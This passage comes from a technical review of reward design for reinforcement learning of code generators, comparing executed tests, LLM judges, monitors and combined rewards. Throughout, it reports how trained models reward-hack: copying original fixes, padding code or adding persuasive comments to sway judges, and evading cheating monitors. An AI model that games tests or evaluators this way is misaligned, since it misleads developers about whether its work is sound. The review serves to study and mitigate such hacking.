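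The rise in clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53% also overstates how much better the generator became at solving tasks. The clean pass rate counts every flagged attempt as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task without the shortcut. Among attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, the generator trained without the monitor passed about 65%, and the one trained with it passed about 61%. The 65% may be inflated, because agents that take shortcuts on hard tasks leave mostly easier tasks in the unflagged group. Still, much of the 20-point gain probably comes from tasks the generator could already solve without a shortcut. Running both generators in an environment where no shortcut works would show how much.

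The monitor was useful even if it taught the generator no new skills. In the run without the monitor, the test pass rate stayed high while clean passes dropped sharply late in training, so a developer who followed only the test results would have missed the decline.

Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, as evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned more broadly, acting against its developers' intentions in settings other than coding. They add that earlier experiments of this kind primed the model to hack, for instance through prompts or fine-tuning, so their results may apply less to models that find hacks unaided.

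### What an evaluator reads but does not run

Besides the program's behavior, an evaluator may read comments, variable names, documentation and the agent's own account of its work. Any of these can change the score without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on programs that differed only in such surface features. Longer variable names made judges more favorable, and the surface changes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the study found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

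These judges scored fixed programs. A generator or agent that keeps adjusting to a judge can find the judge's weaknesses without anyone planting them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent that looks for defects in code raised the score its judge gave it by rewording its output, while its precision in identifying defects did not change.

Wong and colleagues saw something similar in reinforcement learning. They trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole in the testing and penalized it whenever a judge suspected cheating. Most runs learned to cheat anyway, and the judge missed more cheating when the code came with explanatory text. They also simulated judges that were wrong at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated judges did as well as or better than real judges that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors contain no pattern for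 the generator to learn, so an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of programs is a weak guide to how well it will work in training.

#### Planted preferences

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better work or a weakness in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the weakness themselves. Their reward was

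$$\text{reward} = \text{judge's score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions, with four features for each.

The generator exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. In those runs the total reward kept rising while the judge's own score stalled or fell. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. In the other two settings the feature was probably too rare for the generator to discover.

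The generator also discovered features sooner when they tended to occur in good answers. This is a concern for code because sound programs often have comments and tidy structure. A generator trained on an evaluator that rewards these features would probably start to exaggerate them early.

To see how the bonus redirects an update, suppose four programs differ in true quality. At first only the two worst have the favored feature, and later all four do.

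| Program | True quality | Early score | Early GRPO advantage | Later score | Later GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.45 | 1.2 | +1.26 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.34 | 1.1 | +0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | −0.63 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.45 | 0.8 | −1.26 |

In the early group, the update favors the two worst programs. Once every program has the feature, the bonus cancels and the advantages follow true quality again, although the generator keeps producing the feature. Length is more troublesome because it has no upper limit. Some programs in a group will always be longer than others, so an evaluator that favors length can push the generator toward longer programs for the whole run.

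### A judge that operates the page

The Qwen Team's web page generators, mentioned earlier, learned to write ever longer styling and script code for judges that looked at screenshots or read the source code. Such a judge can read the code for a menu or a form but can't see whether it works when clicked. More code gives the judge more signs of effort and apparent features.

The team then built an interactive judge that bases its score on what happens when the page runs. After software has extracted the page's structure and prepared a checklist, the judge works in three stages:

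1. A planning model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling, in a single pass.
2. A server carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the checklist.

Writing all the actions in advance takes less compute than letting an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it prevents one bad choice from leading to another. But the plan can't adapt, so if a window fails to open, the remaining actions may test nothing useful.

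In reinforcement learning, the interactive judge kept the length of the generated code stable and led to higher test scores than either static judge. The team attributes this to rewarding runtime behavior rather than source code, but the interactive judge also receives the source code and may just give more weight to what it sees on the page. Testing a version without access to the code would show whether reading the code still creates a risk. The paper presents the comparison as curves and does not explain how the team calculated the test scores, so it is unclear how large the advantage is and whether the measure is independent.

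Rejection-sampling fine-tuning provides better evidence of real improvement. The team used the interactive judge to select the best of four pages for each task and trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the results. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its Elo rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. People don't share the judge's particular blind spots, so the human result suggests that the selected pages were better. However, the team compared the model only with itself before fine-tuning, not with a version trained on randomly chosen pages, which might also have improved.

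The paper's appendix on the interactive judge does not test whether a generator can exploit the judge. One variant of the judge gave the planner the checklist to help it choose more relevant actions. This raised the Elo ratings of both tested models by about 15 points. The standard deviation between repeated runs hardly changed for the Qwen model (10.4 to 10.7) but rose from 5.0 to 11.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper calls the variant an improvement, but higher ratings don't show that the judge has become more accurate.

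### Over-optimization

The pattern behind these results predates coding agents. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who trained language models against a learned reward model and measured the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. Beyond a certain point, further optimization against the first model lowered the gold score, an effect known as over-optimization. The reward is useful early on, when better work is the easiest way to raise it, but becomes harmful once exploiting the reward's errors is easier.

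Recent experiments with rubrics show the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with one judge and periodically checked them with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run. The training judge's score kept rising, while the stronger judge's score peaked and then fell, by 22 points on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a constant bias in the training judge could not explain this, because it would separate the two scores by a fixed amount rather than make one fall while the other rose.

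*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of reward hacking. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important, which a generator can exploit even if the judge makes no mistakes.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still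 improving at the end.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related idea in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. An evaluator of code might make the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full marks to a file importer that handles only one of two required formats, or crediting error handling because a function's name mentions it.

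The second cause persisted with the strong judge. The three frontier models chose the trained medical model over the original on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% went to accuracy or to things an answer should avoid.

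A checklist drawn from a software specification is likely to have the same imbalance, since specifications mostly list features that should exist. Judges without a rubric noticed a decline that judges with one missed, which gives holistic scores some support. But nobody trained a model against those rubric-free judges, and a generator trained on their scores might learn to exploit them too.

All the models in this experiment answered questions in prose, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. For code, the web page curves and the experiments with judges as monitors are consistent with these results, but they don't provide comparable rates.

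### Which reward is easier to exploit

Test shortcuts can be very common. On the three benchmarks, about 42% of the Qwen-Turbo attempts that would have counted as passes without the monitor had triggered it. But most of them depend on access to something outside the intended task, such as the original fix or the test files, and developers can remove that access or record its use. A program must then produce the right results on hidden tests, which is difficult without solving at least part of the task.

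Exploits of an evaluator are harder to prevent than exploits of tests because they are part of the program the evaluator has to read. A developer can't ban comments, documentation or long files, because good programs contain them too. A graded score also means the generator can learn an exploit gradually, for example if slightly longer code scores slightly higher. A binary test reward gives no reward for a shortcut until it works completely, although on a hard task the reward is then large.

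But an evaluator can catch hacks that tests miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. However, the agents had not been trained against that judge. When Wong and colleagues trained a generator against a judge, detection broke down in most runs.

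The strength of the evaluator and the length of training also matter. For roughly 100 steps, the generator trained on SWE-RM's score alone kept pace with one trained on tests, while training on AceCodeRM-7B collapsed after about 190 steps. Neither result shows what would happen over the thousands of steps a large developer might use.

On this evidence, graded scores seem easier to exploit than tests in a well-sealed environment, but tests can be the weaker reward in a leaky one. None of these studies compared the rewards directly, which would require training the same generator on the same repository tasks with each reward and then having people inspect the programs. The Qwen Team recommends its whole-repository holistic score as the primary reward, but it reports only fine-tuning on programs that the evaluator selected, not reinforcement learning with the score. The recommendation has therefore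 not been tested under the conditions in which over-optimization appears.

### Updating the evaluator

The Qwen Team replies that no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves, so developers should keep updating the evaluator. The team illustrates this with a schematic diagram, not based on data, in which the generator and evaluator alternately overtake each other. Its closest test of the idea is the experiment with the monitor whose list of patterns grew. The team did not train another generator with a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the updates contributed.

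As with rubrics, one version of the evaluator has to grade every rollout in a group. Scores from before and after an evaluator update aren't comparable, so a developer needs a fixed measure to tell whether the generator is still improving.

A developer can't tell from the training score when an update is due. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's training score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the frontier models' scores had peaked. A developer can instead have a stronger judge regrade a sample of the rollouts. If that judge costs 20 times as much, as in *Rubric Dropout*, regrading 1% of the rollouts adds 20% to the cost of grading.

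Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The generator writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then measure how probable those answers would be without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task and rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token. As $\Delta$ rises towards 0, the generator's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores. $\Delta$ can show that the generator has stopped getting better at following the rubric, but not that the rubric omits something important.

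Another approach makes the target harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

A revised evaluator can also look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers tuned its instructions on 15 directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the judge matched them only 51.9% of the time with the same instructions. In the same way, an evaluator tuned on the latest batch of exploits may recognize those examples but miss similar ones.

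Developers can improve tests and their environments over time, just as they can improve evaluators. A new test is easier to check than a new version of an evaluator, because a developer can run the test on a program known to be correct. Checking the evaluator requires fresh reference judgements on programs that were not used to tune it.

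## Ways to use the score alongside tests

Tests and evaluators make different mistakes, so a developer can use one to limit the harm from the other. The developer can use the evaluator's score to select training examples, add it to the test result, or count it only when the tests pass. The developer can also have the evaluator judge the tasks and tests instead of the generator's programs. Each design is vulnerable to some evaluator errors but not others.

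### Filtering training data

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the score only decides whether a program enters the training set. *The Verification Horizon* measures this ability with a threshold-conditioned score, the average test score of all programs that the evaluator rates at or above a cutoff $\theta$:

$$\bar{S}_{\text{UT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_\theta|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}_\theta} S_{\text{UT},i}$$

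Here $\mathcal{A}_\theta$ is the set of programs with a holistic score of at least $\theta$, and $S_{\text{UT},i}$ is the score of program $i$ on the executed tests.

The order of programs on the same side of the cutoff has no effect on this measure, so an evaluator that ranks poorly can still filter well. Suppose the cutoff is 8 and two evaluators grade the same four programs:

| Program | Test score | Evaluator V | Evaluator W |
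|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

W ranks all four correctly, while V reverses two of the six pairs. But V keeps only A and B, which average 0.85. W also keeps C, which lowers its average to 0.67.

The Qwen Team calculated the threshold-conditioned score for four evaluator models on its NL2Repo validation programs. The number of programs kept is in parentheses.

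| Cutoff | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.572 (198) | 0.550 (220) | 0.535 (225) | 0.548 (212) |
| 8 | 0.615 (139) | 0.595 (129) | 0.610 (133) | 0.611 (118) |
| 9 | 0.652 (81) | 0.683 (52) | 0.640 (65) | 0.671 (61) |
| 10 | 0.721 (30) | 0.795 (19) | 0.753 (20) | 0.719 (18) |

For every model, a higher cutoff selects better programs but leaves fewer of them. Even programs that the evaluator scores 8 or more, which counts as an overall pass, average only about 0.6 on the tests. The team gives no average for the unfiltered programs, so the table doesn't show how much filtering helps.

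DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked programs much less accurately than Qwen 3.7 Plus, yet the programs it selected at a cutoff of 8 average 0.611, compared with 0.595 for those Qwen 3.7 Plus selected. The team concludes that ranking ability does not guarantee filtering quality. The conclusion is true in principle, but this example supports it only weakly because Qwen 3.7 Plus is ahead at the other three cutoffs.

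The counts in the table suggest that the order flips at 8 because Qwen 3.7 Plus gave scores just above that cutoff more readily than DeepSeek did. Of the programs Qwen kept, 60% scored below 9, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. These borderline programs averaged about 0.54 on the tests for Qwen and 0.55 for DeepSeek, while the higher-scoring ones averaged 0.683 and 0.671. If Qwen had kept the two kinds in DeepSeek's proportions, its average would have been 0.612. A developer could correct for this by raising the cutoff. The gap may also be noise, since an average over 120 programs has a standard error of about 0.03 if their test scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

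The two measures can also differ because the filter pools programs from all tasks, while the team's ranking measures compare programs for the same task. An evaluator that gives high scores to every program written for an easy task would do well as a filter, but the training set would then contain few examples of hard tasks. Keeping the best program for each task avoids this, but it also keeps a poor program whenever all the candidates for a task are poor.

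The team also compared the five versions of its evaluation instructions:

| Instructions | Cutoff 7 | Cutoff 8 | Cutoff 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.575 (134) | 0.603 (72) | 0.725 (30) |
| Version 2 | 0.581 (156) | 0.598 (70) | 0.646 (28) |
| Version 3 | 0.588 (120) | 0.620 (46) | 0.608 (13) |
| Version 4 | 0.566 (140) | 0.625 (68) | 0.624 (22) |
| Version 5 | 0.566 (122) | 0.595 (59) | 0.635 (27) |

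*The Verification Horizon* states that version 4 filters best at cutoffs of 8 and 9. Its figures support this only at 8, where version 4 leads version 3 by 0.005. At 9, version 4 comes fourth, and version 1, the worst of the five at ranking, comes first. With 13 to 30 programs per cell, the differences at 9 don't mean much.

#### Training on the filtered programs

The team then tested whether the filter improves a trained model. It wrote specifications for existing GitHub repositories, had an in-house model generate programs from them, and removed failed runs such as empty outputs and timeouts. This left 19,050 attempts. The same in-house model then graded its own programs, and about half scored 8 or higher. (The text says that 9,294 passed the filter, but the results table says 9,139.)

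Qwen 3.6 Turbo, the model the team fine-tuned, scored 11.41 before training. The table shows its average score over three runs at successive checkpoints, with network access blocked.

| Training data | Examples | 150 steps | 300 steps | 426 or 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Score of 8 or higher | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
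| All attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

With equal amounts of data, the model trained on the filtered set had a final score 1.91 points higher than the one trained on the random set. Training on the random set added 10.20 points over the untrained model, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the filter. The 1.91-point lead is also smaller than the swings between checkpoints of the model trained on all attempts, which fell by 1.99 points and then rose by 3.60. The filter probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

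The unfiltered set produced the best model, at 24.75, with 600 training steps rather than 426. The team describes the filtered set as the more efficient option, but that comparison leaves out the grading. The evaluator had to run an agent session on each of the 19,050 programs to select the 9,139. Based on these results, a developer who already has the programs and can run the extra training steps has no reason to discard about half of them. Filtering makes more sense when training steps are limited or when the same filtered set will train many models.

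The experiment also lacks a comparison with a test-based filter. The specifications came from real repositories, many of which presumably have test suites, so the team could have kept the programs with the highest test scores instead. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the evaluator selects anything the tests would have missed.

Another experiment in *The Verification Horizon* suggests that discarding poor examples can be wasteful. The team collected 125,528 conversations between its engineers and a coding assistant, and a judge model labeled each reply as positive, neutral or negative based on the user's response. Ordinary fine-tuning, which gives all replies equal weight, averaged 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Reducing the weight of the negative replies to 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and ignoring them gave 37.2%. Some of this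 variation may be noise, since it is odd that half weight did worse than no weight. Still, even an unsuccessful reply can contain useful steps, such as finding the right file.

A method that explicitly made the negative replies less likely reached 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. A filter can't explicitly make rejected programs less likely, because it removes them before training.

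Filtering can therefore still work when the evaluator confuses good programs with excellent ones, or when it rejects some good programs but there are plenty of candidates. It does not work well when the evaluator accepts bad programs. The generator has less opportunity to exploit such errors than in reinforcement learning, because the developer selects the programs once and the generator does not keep adapting to the evaluator's scores.

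### Adding the score to the test result

In reinforcement learning, the simplest combination is a weighted sum of the test result $T$, which is 1 or 0, and the evaluator's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$r = w\,T + (1-w)\,s$$

Suppose a developer gives the tests a weight of 0.4 and the evaluator 0.6. A program that fails the tests but scores 0.9 gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A program that passes but scores 0.2 gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the failing program ranks higher. In general, this happens whenever

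$$s_{\text{fail}} - s_{\text{pass}} > \frac{w}{1-w}$$

With a weight of 0.4 on the tests, a failing program outranks a passing one only if its score is more than 0.67 higher. At 0.5, a failing program can at most tie, and only if it scores 1 while the passing one scores 0. For finished attempts, SWE-RM adds the score to the test result, which has the same effect as equal weights.

Equal weights prevent a failing program from getting a higher reward than a passing one only if the test result is binary. If $T$ is instead the test pass rate, a program that passes 95% of the tests and has an evaluator score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.775, while one that passes every test and has an evaluator score of 0.5 gets 0.75.

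Even when a failing program can't rank first, training may still reinforce it. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group in which one program passes:

| Program | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, score 0.2 | +0.94 | +1.32 |
| Fails, score 0.9 | +1.05 | +0.60 |
| Fails, score 0.3 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Fails, score 0.2 | −1.15 | −1.08 |

With equal weights, the update favors the passing program most but also makes the failing program with the score of 0.9 more likely. Whether this is good depends on why the tests and the evaluator disagree. The failing program may be a correct fix that failed because the tests import a function name missing from the task description, as in the pylint example. In that case, the added score partly makes up for the faulty tests. But if the program is wrong and only looks convincing, the update teaches the generator to write more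 programs like it.

How much each part influences the update depends on how widely its values vary within the group, as well as on its weight. If one program out of 16 passes, the test results have a standard deviation of 0.24, which the 0.4 weight reduces to about 0.10. Evaluator scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6 would contribute 0.12, so the evaluator would influence the update more. If half the programs pass, the tests contribute 0.20 and matter more. A weighted sum therefore relies most on the evaluator when few programs pass, which is when the developer has the fewest successes to check it against.

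Fixed weighted sums are nevertheless common. Masud and colleagues give the example of PPO-Coder, which adds the execution result to measures of how closely the program's structure and data flow match a reference solution. They consider this approach simple but fragile, because a score that varies on every program can dominate a sparse test result.

Adding a quality score to the reward does not always reduce correctness. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a code-quality score from automatic analysis tools to the reward and trained three small models on 200 Python problems. On held-out problems, these models wrote code with higher quality scores than models trained without the added score, and their code was correct about as often. The analysis tools were fixed programs rather than language models, so the result provides little evidence about adding a holistic score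 that a generator can influence with persuasive comments.

Because the score can rise without the programs getting better, a developer needs a separate measure of their quality. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write small web apps, using a reward that includes scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges. It evaluates the trained models with Claude Opus 4.6, and a separate comparison judge is given only the request and images of the two pages. Using a different model for evaluation is better than reusing the training judge, although two models from the same developer may miss the same flaws.

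Adding the score to the test result suits a developer who trusts the evaluator enough to let the generator learn from failing programs. This works despite occasional faults in the tests and random evaluator errors, as long as enough programs pass and enough fail to keep the test result influential. It doesn't work if the evaluator consistently overrates some kind of failing program.

### Counting the score only after the tests pass

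A developer who doesn't trust the evaluator's scores on failing programs can ignore them. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, used this reward to train a code generator:

$$r = F + T + T \cdot s$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $T$ is 1 if the program passes every test. The score $s$ counts only when $T$ is 1. A program that fails any test therefore gets at most 1 point, while a correctly formatted program that passes them all gets between 2 and 3. In the group of four from the previous table, the passing program would get an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, regardless of their evaluator scores.

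One evaluator scores the reasoning that the generator writes before its program, not the program itself. For the training data, a language model wrote an improved version and a deliberately damaged version of each piece of reasoning. The evaluator learned to score the better version higher.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was trained with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The average covers nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including four not shown here.

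| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | Tests, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Average of all nine | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

Adding the score raised the average by 2.5 points, but about two-thirds of that rise seems to come from just seven problems. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with 41 easy and 53 medium problems, which would mean gains of four easy problems and three medium ones. These few problems affect the average so much because each column counts equally, however few problems it contains. The score did not help on the hard LiveCodeBench problems.

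The evaluator was also not very accurate. On 187 pairs of reasoning processes for LiveCodeBench problems, it preferred the better one 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the design works with a weak evaluator, or the gain has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. During training, the evaluator only has to compare the reasoning behind correct programs. The test didn't measure this most important judgement, because each pair contained sound reasoning that led to a correct program and flawed reasoning that led to an incorrect one.

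Fan and colleagues also tried multiplying the score by the test pass rate instead of by the all-or-nothing result. This softer version consistently did worse on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 training steps, which they attribute to the generator exploiting unreliable scores on incorrect programs. That explanation fits the earlier results on partial credit, but the paper reports the comparison only as curves for a single model.

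#### Groups in which every program fails

Ignoring the score on failing programs has a cost. If all the programs in a group fail, they all get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them, as with a binary reward. (In the version by Fan and colleagues, differences in format could still produce an update.) If all of them pass, their scores can still separate them. For groups of 16, assuming that the evaluator never gives exact ties, the share of groups that produce an update is:

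| Chance that a rollout passes | Tests only | Score after a pass | Score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

This design therefore helps on tasks the generator has nearly mastered, where the score can favor the more efficient or readable of several working programs. It doesn't help on tasks the generator can't yet solve.

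If the score counts only for programs that pass the tests, evaluator errors on failing programs don't affect the reward, but some errors on passing programs can still distort training. When every program in a group passes, GRPO can turn tiny, meaningless score differences into a full-sized update. A generator could also learn to pass the tests and then add things that raise the score, such as unnecessary documentation. The programs would still work, so the damage is smaller than when an evaluator rewards programs that fail. A developer can limit it further by rounding the score to a few levels to remove small differences.

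If the evaluator's score counted only when a repository passed every test, it would count for very few programs. In the Qwen validation, even programs with an evaluator score of 10 averaged no more than 0.8 on the tests. The condition could instead be basic, such as requiring that the package installs and its main command starts, much as Mehta and colleagues required existing tests to keep passing. The evaluator's score would then distinguish among programs that meet this condition, and a program with a fatal import error could not earn a high reward for good code elsewhere.

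### Screening tasks and tests

In the remaining design, the evaluator examines each training task, not the generator's programs, and removes tasks whose tests would give a misleading reward.

For bug-repair tasks, the Qwen Team's task-quality judge rates the instructions on a four-level scale, from well defined to nearly impossible to understand, and classifies the tests as consistent with the instructions, stricter, or more lenient.

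The team found one task whose instructions are just the words "do-while loop". Its tests also check support for an operator that isn't in the instructions, so code that only adds a correct loop would fail. Another task is to fix a package that can't be imported when an optional library is missing, but its tests check unrelated physics calculations, so a program could pass without fixing the import.

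The team compared several versions of the judge with human labels. Each version takes a majority vote over three or five sessions. Precision is the share of tasks the judge accepted that the human labels also accept, and recall is the share of good tasks that the judge accepted. (The paper doesn't say which class it treats as positive, but this is the natural reading.)

| Judge | Instructions clear: precision | Instructions clear: recall | Tests match: precision | Tests match: recall |
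|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| With example judgements | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| With examples and the known fix | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Suitable tests are harder to recognize than clear instructions because the judge has to work out which behavior the tests check. Giving the judge the known fix raised its recall for suitable tests from 78.7% to 87.2%, although precision fell slightly. These percentages are consistent with only 47 tasks having suitable tests, so the improvement in recall would be four tasks.

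A precision of 75.9% means about a quarter of the tasks the judge accepted still had mismatched tests. The fraction in a real training set would depend on how many bad tasks the set had before screening. Screening reduces the number of faulty tests but leaves many, and a generator can still learn from them.

Reinforcement learning on the screened tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. Part of this gain may come from better use of compute rather than from corrected updates, since removing a task that every program fails only frees rollouts for other tasks. Removing a task corrects the training signal only when some programs pass its faulty tests and others fail them.

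Screening tasks has two practical advantages over scoring programs. Collecting three votes on a task takes three judge sessions, whereas grading every rollout in a run like those of Li and colleagues would take 224 per task. The judge also never reads the generator's output, so the generator can't learn to persuade it, and the judge's accuracy on tasks does not decline as training goes on.

The design can still work if the judge rejects some good tasks, as long as the developer has many more. It would be more harmful if the judge tended to mistake difficult tasks for unclear ones, because that would remove the tasks a strong generator could learn the most from.

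#### Letting an evaluator choose the test

In a related design, a model looks for faults in the program, but the reward depends on the result of running a test. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads a program and proposes one test case that it predicts the program will fail. A separate validator checks the program on that case. If the test is valid and the program fails it, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

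The method rests on a simple identity. A program is correct only if it passes every possible test, which is the same as passing the test it is most likely to fail:

$$\text{correct} = \min_{c}\, R(c)$$

Here $R(c)$ is 1 if the program passes test $c$ and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic would always find a failing test if one existed, so a single execution would be enough.

If the critic reports a fault that isn't there, the program passes the proposed test and keeps its reward. But if the critic misses a real fault, a broken program gets full reward. Training the critic alongside the generator is meant to keep such misses rare. The validator also needs the correct output for any input the critic proposes, which is easier to get for a short function with a reference solution than for a repository with an open-ended specification.

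Wu and colleagues report that their new method had the highest average scores on code among the methods they compared, including AceCoder's reward model and its rule-based reward. It scored 53.2 with one 7-billion-parameter model and 56.6 with the instruction-tuned version, using only 9% as much training data. They also tested the method on biographies, where checking every fact is possible but takes a lot of work. It reached a factual accuracy of 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 0.867 with about 439,000. The biography results show more clearly why a chosen check can replace many routine ones, though a fact in a biography is usually easier to isolate than a fault in a program.

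### Choosing a design

In their survey, Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the primary reward wherever they are available. They add that a developer can run expensive tests selectively as a condition and use other signals to choose among programs. Scores from a model should refine the reward for correct code but never make up for failed tests. Masud and colleagues therefore warn against weighted sums that allow this and recommend conditions or filters, citing Posterior-GRPO as one example.

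This advice is sensible when the tests are good. When the tests reject many correct programs, a strict condition prevents the evaluator from correcting those errors, so a developer should screen the tests before making them a condition. The survey also reviews published designs without comparing them experimentally. It covers papers up to December 2025 and has no task category for generating whole repositories.

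The survey recommends giving feedback at the finest level where it is reliable. A compiler error identifies a line, so a penalty can apply to that line. *BoT-GRPO* uses compiler messages this way and spreads each penalty over nearby code. It does the same with faults reported by a language model, which is riskier because the model may identify the wrong line. A holistic score covers the whole program without showing which part deserves credit, so it should apply to the whole program unless the evaluator can locate faults accurately.

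Masud and colleagues also ask developers to report how results change with the weights, how well the score agrees with the tests, and whether the two diverge during training. Checking for divergence is the most useful of these for a holistic score, because if the score keeps rising while test results stall, the developer can stop training or reduce the evaluator's weight before the generator gets much worse.

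The table below matches the designs to common tasks. No study has compared the designs on whole repositories, so that match is an inference from the evidence above.

| Task | What tests can settle | Suitable use of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Short program with thorough tests | Nearly all of correctness | Count the score after the tests pass, to favor efficient or readable code |
| Bug repair in an existing repository | Most of correctness, if the tests match the task | Screen the tasks first, then add a score that can't lift a failing program above a passing one |
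| Web page | Whether the page loads and basic functions work | Score pages that load, using a judge that operates them |
| Whole repository from a specification | Whether the program installs, starts and meets the requirements with tests | Filter training data, or score only programs that install and start |

For bug repair, a monitor of the agent's actions can also be used to deny the reward to a patch copied from the original project, even if it passes the tests. For whole repositories, a developer who wants to use the Qwen evaluator's score in reinforcement learning, not just as a filter, could start with the condition in the last row and compare the resulting generator with one trained on the test pass rate alone.
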